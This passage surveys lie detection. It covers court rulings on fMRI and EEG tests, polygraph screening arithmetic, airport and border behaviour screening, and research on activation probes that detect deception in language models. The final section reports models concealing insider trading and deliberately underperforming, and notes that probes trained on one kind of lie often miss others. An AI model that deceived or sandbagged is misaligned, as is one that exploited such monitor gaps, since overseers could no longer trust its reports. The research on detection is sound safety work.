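Laken's second reason for dismissing the "deceptive" result was that, he wrote, a positive result in someone who claims to be telling the truth is accurate only 6% of the time. This sounds as if there was only a 6% chance that Semrau was lying, a reading that Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect".

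The 6% was a specificity, so it means that the test wrongly flags 94% of truthful people. Laken had taken it from the mock sabotage experiment, whose computer scoring had a specificity of 33%. Suppose the test catches every liar and half of the people tested are lying. The base-rate formula then gives

share of flagged people who are lying = (1.00 × 0.5) / (1.00 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.5) = about 52%

The result barely changes the starting estimate of 50%. Laken could fairly have dismissed the second scan as worthless, but he could not use it as evidence that Semrau was probably honest. If the method is that likely to flag honest people as deceptive, there seems to be little reason to trust its other results without independent evidence.

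Laken argued that "not deceptive" results could be trusted, and his report described such a result as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". The test caught all the saboteurs in the mock sabotage experiment, but there were only nine.

### The ruling, factor by factor

Pham accepted that Laken was qualified and went through the Daubert factors:

| Factor | Finding | Main reason |
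|---|---|---|
| Testing | In favor of admission | Researchers can test the theory and had done so in the laboratory |
| Peer review | In favor of admission | Journals had published studies by Laken and others |
| Error rate | Against | Nobody knew the rate in real cases |
| Standards | Against | None existed for real cases, and Laken seemed to have broken his own protocol |
| General acceptance | Against | Researchers in the field said that the method was not ready |

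The two favorable findings were weak. Pham noted that researchers had published only 13 studies between 2001 and 2008, each with between five and 31 participants, and that only three of them had tried to tell lies from truths in individuals. More studies had appeared since then.

Pham compared the lack of an error rate to a similar problem in an earlier polygraph case, United States v. Cordoba. An expert there cited laboratory error rates of 5% to 10%, but the court held that those rates did not apply to real examinations.

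Laken objected that it would be difficult to measure error rates in real cases. Pham replied that researchers could certainly address the method's other weaknesses, and that it might one day be admissible even without a real-world error rate. He therefore did not require a field trial that may be impossible to run.

The third scan counted against Laken because none of the studies he cited had retested people who failed. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have again indicated that Semrau was being deceptive. If a test catches 80% of liars each time and the attempts are independent, a liar's chance of passing at least once rises from 20% with one attempt to 49% with three.

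Pham could quote two of Cephos's own scientific advisers on general acceptance. Kozel and George had written with a colleague in 2008 that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection".

### Rule 403 and the appeal

Pham also recommended excluding the scans under Rule 403, for three reasons. Semrau's lawyer had arranged the test without telling the prosecutors, so they could not suggest questions or observe it. The defense wanted to use the result to make Semrau look credible on the central issue of the trial. And Pham did not see how the testimony would help the jury, because Laken could not say whether any particular answer was true.

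Earlier appeals court rulings on secret polygraph tests held that a defendant who takes one risks nothing, since nobody will ever hear about a failure. Laken testified that he would never have released an unfavorable result in Semrau's case. This objection is right about undisclosed repeat tests but not about a single private test. If a test is right 80% of the time for liars and truthful people alike, and equal numbers of each take it once in private, 80% of those who pass are truthful, just as if prosecutors had arranged the test. But if everyone can try three times and show the court only a pass, 99% of the truthful people and 49% of the liars will have one to show, so only 67% of the people who offer a pass are truthful. A court can allow for this only if it knows how many tests the person took. In Semrau's case it did, because Laken disclosed all three.

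The trial judge adopted Pham's recommendations, so the jury never heard about the scans. It convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud, all for visits billed under the better-paid code, and acquitted him of every charge about the movement tests. The first scan had found him truthful about the billing codes, and the second had found him deceptive about the movement tests. The verdicts don't establish whether he lied, but they give the scans little support.

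Semrau appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, which upheld the exclusion in September 2012. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012) describes the question of whether to admit such evidence as new for any jurisdiction in the country. The judges had to decide whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion, and they could not consider research published after the hearing, so their decision concerns what was known about fMRI in 2010.

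Stranch raised the problem, more basic than the missing error rate, that only Semrau knew whether his denials were lies, so nobody could check any of the three results. She also wrote that what Laken called a "huge false positive problem" could justify retesting anyone until they passed.

*More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic science and law blog from the following month, finds the opinion unclear about which error rate applied to what, but praises the judges for recognizing that one number is not enough to describe a test's accuracy. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, thought the decision was right given what was known about the method. He was not neutral, since he and his colleagues had given the prosecutor information before the hearing.

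Semrau's lawyers pointed out that the Sixth Circuit had quickly accepted another new technology, DNA testing. Stranch answered, citing Scheffer, that a DNA expert tells jurors something outside their knowledge, whereas a polygraph examiner only adds another opinion about whether a witness is truthful. But she left open the possibility that advances in technology could one day change the balance under Rule 403.

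### Other American cases

Two state courts ruled on fMRI lie tests at about the same time. One ruling came in Wilson v. Corestaff Services, a New York employment case in which the plaintiff offered a Cephos scan to show that an important witness was telling the truth. The judge excluded the scan in May 2010, on the second day of the Semrau hearing. He applied the Frye test but relied mainly on the principle that only jurors may judge credibility, an objection that more accurate scanning would not remove.

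In Maryland v. Smith, Gary Smith, a former Army Ranger accused of killing his roommate, wanted the jury to hear about a brain scan that supported his account. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, Judge Eric Johnson excluded the evidence in 2012, a month before the Semrau appeal decision, because scientists did not generally accept the method.

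One Iowa court viewed brain fingerprinting more favorably. Terry Harrington had been in prison since the late 1970s for the murder of a night watchman when Farwell tested him in 2000. Farwell reported that Harrington's brain responses showed recognition of details of his alibi but not of the crime. The trial judge who heard Harrington's request for a new trial found that the established P300 part of the method met the Daubert standard. But he denied the request because he did not think the test would probably have changed the verdict.

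In 2003 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned Harrington's conviction because prosecutors had not given defense lawyers police reports about another suspect. The court said it did not need to consider the brain test. Harrington v. State therefore provides no appellate support for brain fingerprinting, although people often cite it as a success for the method.

The trial judge's finding still matters because a recognition test partly avoids the objection that lie detection takes over the jury's job of judging credibility. The expert testifies only about whether a person knows certain details. But Harrington took the test 23 years after the murder, and a guilty man could have forgotten the details that Farwell chose.

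### India

In 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma, a student, of poisoning her former fiancé. The judge relied in part on an EEG method called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling. Sharma sat silently with electrodes on her head and listened to first-person statements, including one about buying arsenic, mixed with neutral ones. The method's inventor claimed it could distinguish people who remembered doing something from people who only knew about it, which Peth's fMRI classifier failed to do even in a laboratory.

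In 2010, in Selvi v. State of Karnataka, India's Supreme Court ruled that the police cannot force anyone to take a brain-based test, a polygraph test or a "truth serum" interrogation. The judges considered the methods' reliability but based the decision on the rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. People may still volunteer, with safeguards such as access to a lawyer and consent given before a magistrate. Even then, courts cannot admit the results as evidence, though they may admit something the police discover because of them, such as a weapon.

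In Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar (2025), the court set aside a lower court's order accepting a police plan to interrogate all the accused in a case while they were drugged, and it confirmed that such tests require consent.

A more accurate test would do better under the Daubert factors but would not answer the objection in Selvi. If the wrong is forcing people to reveal what they know, a method that detects that knowledge more accurately is more intrusive. The objection is also stronger against methods that measure something closer to the mechanism of lying.

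### Better than what?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer criticizes how courts have judged lie detection, arguing in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010) that a method can fall short of scientific standards and still improve on what courts do without it. When a judge excludes a lie detector, jurors still have to decide who is lying, and they do so by watching the witness, often for the wrong signs.

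Schauer adds that the standard should depend on what a party wants to prove. A test too unreliable to convict someone might still be reliable enough to raise a reasonable doubt. *Overcoming objections to the admissibility of lie-detection evidence*, in Solicitors Journal, similarly asks why English courts forbid lie detection but admit other obscure expert evidence.

Some simple calculations show the force of this argument and its main weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a defendant is lying. If a juror no more accurate than the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review believes the defendant, the chance of a lie falls only to 46%. Now suppose the defendant passes an fMRI test that clears a third of truthful people, as the mock sabotage test did. The value of the pass depends on how many liars the test catches:

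| Evidence that the defendant is truthful | Chance that the defendant is lying |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A juror believes the defendant | 46% |
| A pass on a test that catches 90% of liars | 23% |
| A pass on a test that catches two-thirds of liars | 50% |

The test is much better than a juror in the third row and useless in the last. The mock sabotage experiment was too small to show which row applies. A judge would therefore need the error rate that Pham asked for even to apply Schauer's standard, because deciding whether the test is better than a juror requires knowing how often it is wrong.

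Another reply is that jurors do not rely on demeanor alone. At Semrau's trial, they learned that the switch to the better-paid code in Mississippi came 20 days after Medicare cut its payment for the old one. They also heard that Semrau had refused a request to update the forms the psychiatrists filled in. Such evidence is a better guide to intent than a witness's face, so a real jury may do better than the juror in the table. However, the relevant comparison is between the same jury with and without evidence from the test. Even a weak test could help if jurors gave it no more weight than it deserved.

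It is uncertain whether jurors would give brain scans too much weight. In a 2011 experiment by David McCabe, Alan Castel and Matthew Rhodes, mock jurors read a summary of a murder trial. More of them voted to convict when the evidence included an fMRI lie test than when it included a polygraph test or no lie test. The effect disappeared when the summary included a cross-examination that questioned the scan's validity. That supports Kennedy's confidence in jurors, though reading a summary is very different from sitting through a trial, and a lawyer has to know which questions to ask in cross-examination.

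Schauer's distinction between raising doubt and proving guilt also has a problem. If defendants could present a passed test as evidence, jurors might wonder why other defendants had not. Judges could tell jurors not to consider this, but an innocent defendant who declined a test that flags two-thirds of honest people as lying would depend on jurors following that instruction.

New Mexico already takes something like Schauer's approach to the polygraph, generally admitting the evidence if the examination meets certain conditions. In Lee v. Martinez (2004), the state's Supreme Court rejected a proposal to end the practice, leaving the remaining doubts to cross-examination. New Mexico could draw on decades of polygraph research and a large profession with its own standards, but no comparable record exists for brain scans.

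### Why German courts accept statement analysis

German courts reject the polygraph but allow psychologists to assess the credibility of witness statements. In December 1998 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, held that the polygraph was completely unsuitable as evidence. Seven months later, it set out how psychologists should assess a witness's statement, using content criteria like those illustrated earlier with the two alibis.

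Under the 1999 ruling, the expert starts by assuming that the witness's statement is untrue. The expert then considers how the witness could have come to make it without experiencing the events, for example through invention or someone else's suggestions, and checks whether the witness would have been capable of that. The expert concludes that the witness is describing a real experience only if the findings rule out these explanations. Courts mainly ask for such reports in sexual abuse cases with little evidence besides the accuser's statement.

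Statement analysis would also do poorly on the Daubert factors, because it has no fixed cutoff and its error rate in real cases is as hard to establish as the polygraph's. A critic like Schauer could fairly say that German courts accept statement analysis but reject the polygraph, though both are uncertain.

One reason for the difference may be that German criminal courts have no separate jury. Professional judges, usually sitting with lay judges, decide guilt together and give written reasons, so there is no jury whose role an expert on credibility could usurp, which is what American judges fear. The judges can also check the expert's analysis. If an expert says that a child's account includes an odd complication that a child would be unlikely to invent, the judges can read the passage and disagree. They cannot check a score computed from thousands of voxels in this way.

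### Verdicts from software

So far, an expert has had to explain the scan in court. But an automatic lie detector could produce a result without an expert, and a lawyer might offer that result directly as evidence. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if a human witness offering the same conclusion would have to meet them. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The drafters' example was an AI system that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis, but the wording would seem to cover a program that labels a witness's answers as lies.

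The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the draft rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department argued in its comment that the rule would serve little purpose because existing rules already apply to the evidence it covers, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others have warned that judges are accepting AI evidence at face value.

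In June 2026 the committee that oversees the rules sent the draft back for further study. At a meeting in Boston on October 15, invited experts had trouble defining "AI-generated" without including ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were close to shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). For now, each judge must interpret the existing rules to decide whether an automated lie detector's output has to meet the Rule 702 standard when no expert presents it.

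## Why security agencies use tests that courts exclude

A lawyer who wants a jury to hear about a lie test has to persuade a judge that the method is reliable, but an agency can test its own staff without having to persuade anyone of that. When the National Research Council published its review in 2003, 11 US federal agencies were screening employees with polygraphs, although the government had argued in Scheffer that courts-martial should not hear polygraph results.

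An employee who fails a screening test can seldom get a court to examine it. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

### No incident to ask about

A detective can ask a suspect, "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both know what would make the answer a lie. An examiner screening employees has no specific incident to ask about and must use broader questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" Someone who once mentioned a project's name to a spouse may not know whether the truthful answer is yes. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers to such questions.

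Screening job applicants adds another difficulty, because the agency wants to know what they will do. An applicant who lies about having smoked marijuana in college will not necessarily become a spy.

Nearly all polygraph research concerns specific incidents. The National Research Council based its accuracy figures on 57 studies, and only four imitated screening, by asking general questions after a mock incident. It found one field study of applicant screening, and that study was flawed. The council therefore concluded that the polygraph is almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigations, but it could not say by how much.

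### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council illustrated screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than it thought polygraph testing could achieve. An agency could set a "suspicious" threshold that catches eight of the ten spies, or a "friendly" one that fails very few loyal employees.

| Result | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
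|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the suspicious threshold, the agency suspects 1,606 people and cannot tell from the charts which eight are spies. With the friendly threshold, the test gives 47 wrong verdicts, whereas passing all 10,000 employees without testing would give ten.

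The results are worse with a more realistic test. If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is the laboratory median of 0.85, catching eight spies means failing about 2,660 loyal employees, and catching two means failing about 105.

The rarity of spies matters more than the quality of the test, so measuring the brain more directly would not solve the problem. Suppose an agency screened 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test as good as the P300 test for hidden surnames, which had an AUC of 98%. If the threshold were set to catch eight of the spies, about 195 loyal employees would also fail. For spies to make up half of those who failed, the AUC would have to be about 99.8%.

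The council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies". The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) describes how Congress told the department to take the review into account when revising its polygraph program. Under a 2006 rule, the department stopped routinely testing everyone in sensitive jobs and generally required a specific reason for a test, though it kept some random testing.

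### The agencies' case for testing anyway

Agencies can accept this arithmetic and still defend the polygraph, because they also want it to deter spying. Employees who expect a test may be less inclined to sell secrets. The council thought this likely, and said the polygraph could deter people even if it did not detect lies, so long as they believed it worked. But the council found very little scientific evidence about what produces or prevents deterrence.

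Some spies were not deterred. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union. The council also considered Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. A friendly test that catches two spies in ten would miss the same spy three times in a row about half the time, even if each test were an independent chance to catch him. If he reacted similarly each time, he would be even more likely to pass all three.

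Fear of the test also affects loyal people. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left some officers effectively suspended for years. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, described the effect on morale as devastating.

The agencies' other main argument is that polygraph tests prompt people to confess. Brian O'Neill took about a dozen of the tests in 27 years at the CIA. In Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, he writes that examiners have led strong applicants to volunteer minor security infractions, undeclared relationships and decades-old drug use by pointing to an anomaly on the chart. Most of these admissions would not have disqualified the applicants, but they changed how the agency saw them.

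Admissions made during a polygraph test are real information that a background check might never have uncovered. The test had the same kind of success with the 85 Energy Department employees who reacted strongly and then admitted to small breaches. But the number of admissions is little evidence of how well the test detects spies. An applicant who tells the examiner about an old romance has been more candid than one who keeps quiet, yet the agency may think less of him for it. Nobody knows how many of the same admissions a good interviewer would get without the machine.

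Agencies also say that a polygraph result is only one of several inputs, and this is their best argument. Suppose the 1,606 people who fail at the suspicious threshold are all investigated, and the investigation exposes nine spies in ten and wrongly implicates one loyal person in 100. It would expose about seven spies and wrongly implicate about 16 loyal employees. Investigating all 10,000 people would expose nine spies and wrongly implicate about 100 loyal employees, so the polygraph would have saved more than 8,000 investigations but missed two more spies. Doctors use cheap, inaccurate screening tests in this way.

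However, the argument depends on having a more accurate second test for people who fail the first. The council noted that doctors have such a test for patients who screen positive, but that none exists for detecting spies. It advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

In practice the result can count for more than that. O'Neill says that agencies have halted clearances after strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even when nobody had documented disqualifying behavior. The council worried more about agencies trusting employees who pass. It found that many counterintelligence officials believe such employees are "cleared", although most spies pass a test with a friendly threshold. Agencies that believe this may relax the precautions that would have caught those spies.

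### Leak hunts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration began using polygraphs to find people who talked to reporters, sometimes about unclassified matters. *With polygraphs and probes, Trump administration chases even minor leaks* (Taylor, Hesson and colleagues) reports that managers at the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense told staff they would have to take the tests after such information appeared in the press. Homeland Security employees heard they could lose their jobs for refusing. After details of a March meeting leaked, the department tested at least four people who had attended, including Cameron Hamilton, then acting head of the federal disaster agency. One employee resigned rather than take a test, fearing a false accusation. Another went on paid leave after an inconclusive result, although it was unclear whether that test concerned the meeting.

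The practice spread in 2026. Lyn (2026), in *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers*, cites a report by the news outlet MS NOW that FBI director Kash Patel had ordered tests of current and former members of his security detail and of computer staff. An FBI spokesman declined to comment on the tests. Later that year, a senior Justice Department official gave political appointees 48 hours to admit leaking or face possible polygraphs, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, which cites Bloomberg.

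The largest known case is at the Pentagon. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that investigators asked roughly 50 officers and civilians whether they had given classified information to the press, including about munitions shortages during the Iran war. Two unnamed sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*).

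A leak hunt falls between screening and the investigation of a suspect. Examiners can ask about a particular disclosure, and only a few people knew the secret. But if one of 50 people leaked, the base rate is still only 2%. At the council's suspicious threshold, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have a four-in-five chance of failing.

At that threshold, the chance that 50 innocent people would all pass is about one in 6,000. At the friendly threshold, it is about 82%. If the sources are right that nobody failed, the examiners were probably using something close to a friendly threshold, or talking people through their reactions until they were satisfied, which has much the same effect. A leaker would then have had a good chance of passing too. Publishing the result may also weaken deterrence, since the council expected a test to deter people much less once they knew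 that nobody fails it.

The Pentagon is spending $31 million on newer polygraph technology, including scoring algorithms and thermal cameras that look for changes in blood flow. Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes slides from 2021 to 2025 about AI models meant to find deception in speech and text. In one design, a computer-generated interviewer questions a clearance applicant while software estimates the applicant's emotions. A Pentagon official said in July that researchers had trained the models mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies, so the agency would have little evidence about how they work on someone whose career is at stake.

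After Defense News asked about criticism of these plans, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for clearances, said its current research did not include large language models, facial expressions or voice analysis, but that it would keep monitoring those technologies. It did not address the other models for finding deceptive language.

### Watching passengers

Screening is even harder for airports than for spy agencies, because airports have only seconds per person and no employment file. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) program in 2003. By 2012 the program had about 3,000 behavior detection officers at 176 airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, assessed SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013).

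The officers worked in pairs, watching passengers in line and chatting briefly with them. They looked for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each one. Passengers with enough points went to a second stage, averaging 13 minutes, in which officers searched them and their bags and kept talking to them. If the points rose further, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

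At 49 airports over two years, the program produced these figures:

| Stage | Passengers |
|---|---|
| Sent for extra screening | about 61,000 |
| Referred to the police | about 8,700 |
| Arrested | 365 |

Six of every 1,000 passengers the officers pulled aside were arrested. Recorded grounds included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, illegal entry and undeclared cash. TSA said air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for ties to terrorism, but that it was rarely told the results. Nobody knows how many dangerous passengers the officers let through, so the program's sensitivity is unknown.

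The strongest evidence for SPOT was a study published in 2011 by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. It found that SPOT was four to 52 times more likely than random selection to pick out a high-risk passenger, depending on how the researchers defined "high-risk". GAO found several reasons to distrust the comparison. The same officers screened both groups and knew which passengers had been selected at random, so they may have searched those passengers less carefully. Some airports also excluded types of passengers that managers thought it unreasonable to search.

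The scoring system also favored SPOT. Passengers whom officers had picked for their behavior reached the second stage with some of the points needed for a police referral, while randomly selected passengers had few or none. Since the police could arrest only people they met, SPOT would have produced more arrests than random selection even if the behavioral signs meant nothing.

The officers did not apply the signs consistently either. Their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals in two years. Most officers the auditors interviewed said that colleagues could interpret some of the behaviors differently. Research elsewhere also raised the suspicion that officers were choosing passengers by appearance. At an airport in another country, passengers whom officers chose for their behavior drew more follow-up questions than passengers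 chosen at random, but the difference vanished when researchers compared them with people of similar physical appearance.

GAO recommended limiting funding for the program, on which TSA had spent about $900 million, until valid evidence supported it. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, saying that GAO had analyzed its data differently and reached misleading conclusions. GAO replied that it had first repeated the department's analysis using the same techniques.

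TSA then cut funding and shortened its list of signs to 36. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reviewed all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list. Of these, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three provided valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs.

### A virtual border guard

The European Union's research program paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to automate lie detection at borders. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and held trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travelers answered questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software scored their faces for deception. Human guards would see the score along with the results of document checks and decide whom to examine more closely.

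iBorderCtrl's developers filmed 32 people and reported that the system recognized 74% of deceptive and 76% of truthful material. New Scientist reported in 2018 that they hoped to reach 85%. If ten of 10,000 travelers were smugglers, the system would flag about seven smugglers and 2,400 honest travelers at the published rates. At 85%, it would still flag about 1,500 honest travelers.

In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*, Gallagher and Jona (2019) report that Jona tried the lie detector at the Serbian–Hungarian border. She answered 16 questions truthfully, and the software judged four of the answers false. One person's result proves little, but this 25% error rate is close to the 24% of truthful material that the software misjudged in the developers' own test.

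Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency funding the project for its documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the developers' commercial interests, and he sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favor, finding that the agency was wrong to withhold whole documents when only parts of them were commercially sensitive. He appealed for more, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. The courts ruled on access to documents, not on whether the software could detect lies.

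### What the law allows

American law restricts lie detector tests more tightly for private employers than for the government. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, or from punishing a worker who refuses one. The law covers any mechanical or electrical device used to judge honesty, which probably includes a brain scanner. Narrow exceptions allow polygraph tests by some security firms, for example, and by employers investigating a theft who reasonably suspect a particular worker.

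The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars a supermarket from routinely polygraphing its cashiers about missing money, but it exempts federal, state and local governments entirely, so a police force can polygraph every applicant. The Act also lets the federal government test employees of certain defense and intelligence contractors.

CBS News reports that federal law and Pentagon regulations limit when the military may use polygraphs, and that in some kinds of investigation the person must consent to the test or ask for it. But an officer may consent only because they expect that refusing would end their career.

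The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that police, border or asylum authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. It does not ban them, and it does not authorize them where other laws forbid them. Suppliers must manage the risks, test accuracy, document how the system works and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

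The Act covers only AI, so it doesn't apply to an examiner who scores polygraph charts by hand. It already prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Whether the ban covers software marketed as detecting lies from employees' faces may depend on whether lying counts as an emotion.

### Brain measurements in screening

No agency is publicly known to screen employees, applicants or travelers with fMRI or EEG. An intelligence agency might do so in secret, but fMRI scanners are expensive, cannot safely take people with some metal implants, and give poor results if the person moves. Screening would also require extreme accuracy, as the example of the ten spies shows.

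EEG is cheaper than fMRI, but the established EEG tests detect recognition, so the examiner has to decide what a spy should recognize. The CIA paid for some of Farwell's early work on brain fingerprinting. For *Investigative Techniques* (2001), GAO asked the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the Secret Service about the method, and none of them expected to use it. CIA officials thought it was of little use for screening because the examiner needs details that only a guilty person would know.

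Recognition tests would suit a narrower kind of screening better. The National Research Council gives the example of the hundreds of detainees captured in Afghanistan in 2001. Interrogators did not know what each man had done, but they might have known what an Al Qaeda training camp looked like. Suppose 200 of 1,000 detainees had trained at the camp and a test had an AUC of 98%. If the test were set to catch 160 of them, it would wrongly flag about 16 others, so about 91% of those flagged would have trained there. Examiners would still have to rule out other ways of knowing the camp, since a villager who delivered food there would recognize it too.

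## How deception is read from the internal activations of language models

Brain scanners and EEG caps record only faint, indirect signals of neural activity. A researcher with a copy of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can record every number it computes and run the same text through it as many times as needed. If measuring closer to the mechanism gives better evidence of lying, the advantage should be clearest in language models.

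A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a series of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each one. Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers, so researchers have to use examples to find out whether some combination of them changes when the model lies.

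An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for such a combination. It works like the program that Lee's team trained on brain scans, but uses activations instead of voxels.

### Building a probe

Most of the work described below builds on a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

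1. **Collect examples.** The researchers take simple statements of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They put each statement into the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The words of the reply are the same both times.
2. **Record the activations.** They save the numbers from one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. "The blue whale is the" could still become a truth or a falsehood, so the probe cannot rely on whether the finished statement is correct.
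3. **Fit the classifier.** A program finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations.
4. **Set a threshold.** The researchers run the probe on the model's replies to ordinary requests and choose the score that only 1% of those replies exceed.
5. **Test it on new material.** They use replies that the model wrote itself, in situations where it had a reason to deceive.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the formula for the classifier in step 3:

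P(deceptive | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of 2 and 1 give 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 2, and a probability of 88%. Activations of 0.5 and 1 give −1, and a probability of 27%. The researchers score a whole reply by averaging over its tokens.

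A probe's estimated probability of deception is relative to the examples it was trained on. When those examples come from a model instructed either to deceive or to be honest, the probe learns to tell the two instructions apart, much as most fMRI classifiers learn from people who lied because a researcher told them to.

### An impressive result and a faulty threshold

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. They found it without labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) showed that researchers can get a useful truth probe just by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

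Goldowsky-Dill's team used a probe to look for the intention to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues reported that the probe had AUCs above 96% on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. Goldowsky-Dill's team also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

Working at the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?* (2026). They could reproduce its reported 96% detection rate on a role-playing test only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The mistake did not affect the AUC.

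### Probes that work on one kind of lie

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested whether a probe's accuracy depends on model size. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On the smallest models, probes did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of argument apart. They were 70% to 80% accurate on models with at least 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% accurate on a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through and then fell slightly.

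The team then removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could often still tell the two kinds of argument apart. The team repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two of the larger ones. They conclude that these models have many directions related to deception. But an argument for a wrong answer may differ from an argument for a right one in many ways, such as how it uses evidence, so some of the directions may have little to do with deception.

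Natarajan and colleagues tested which choices in building a probe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

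| Probe | Average AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 68.9% |
| Best single probe for all ten | 72.1% |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset | 79.7% |

The last figure is optimistic because the team chose each specialized probe after seeing how all of them had scored on that dataset. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that much of the gain would remain if the kind of deception were known beforehand, but someone monitoring a model may not know which kind to expect.

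Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 99.3% on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate lies from honest replies in those nine. But a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another.

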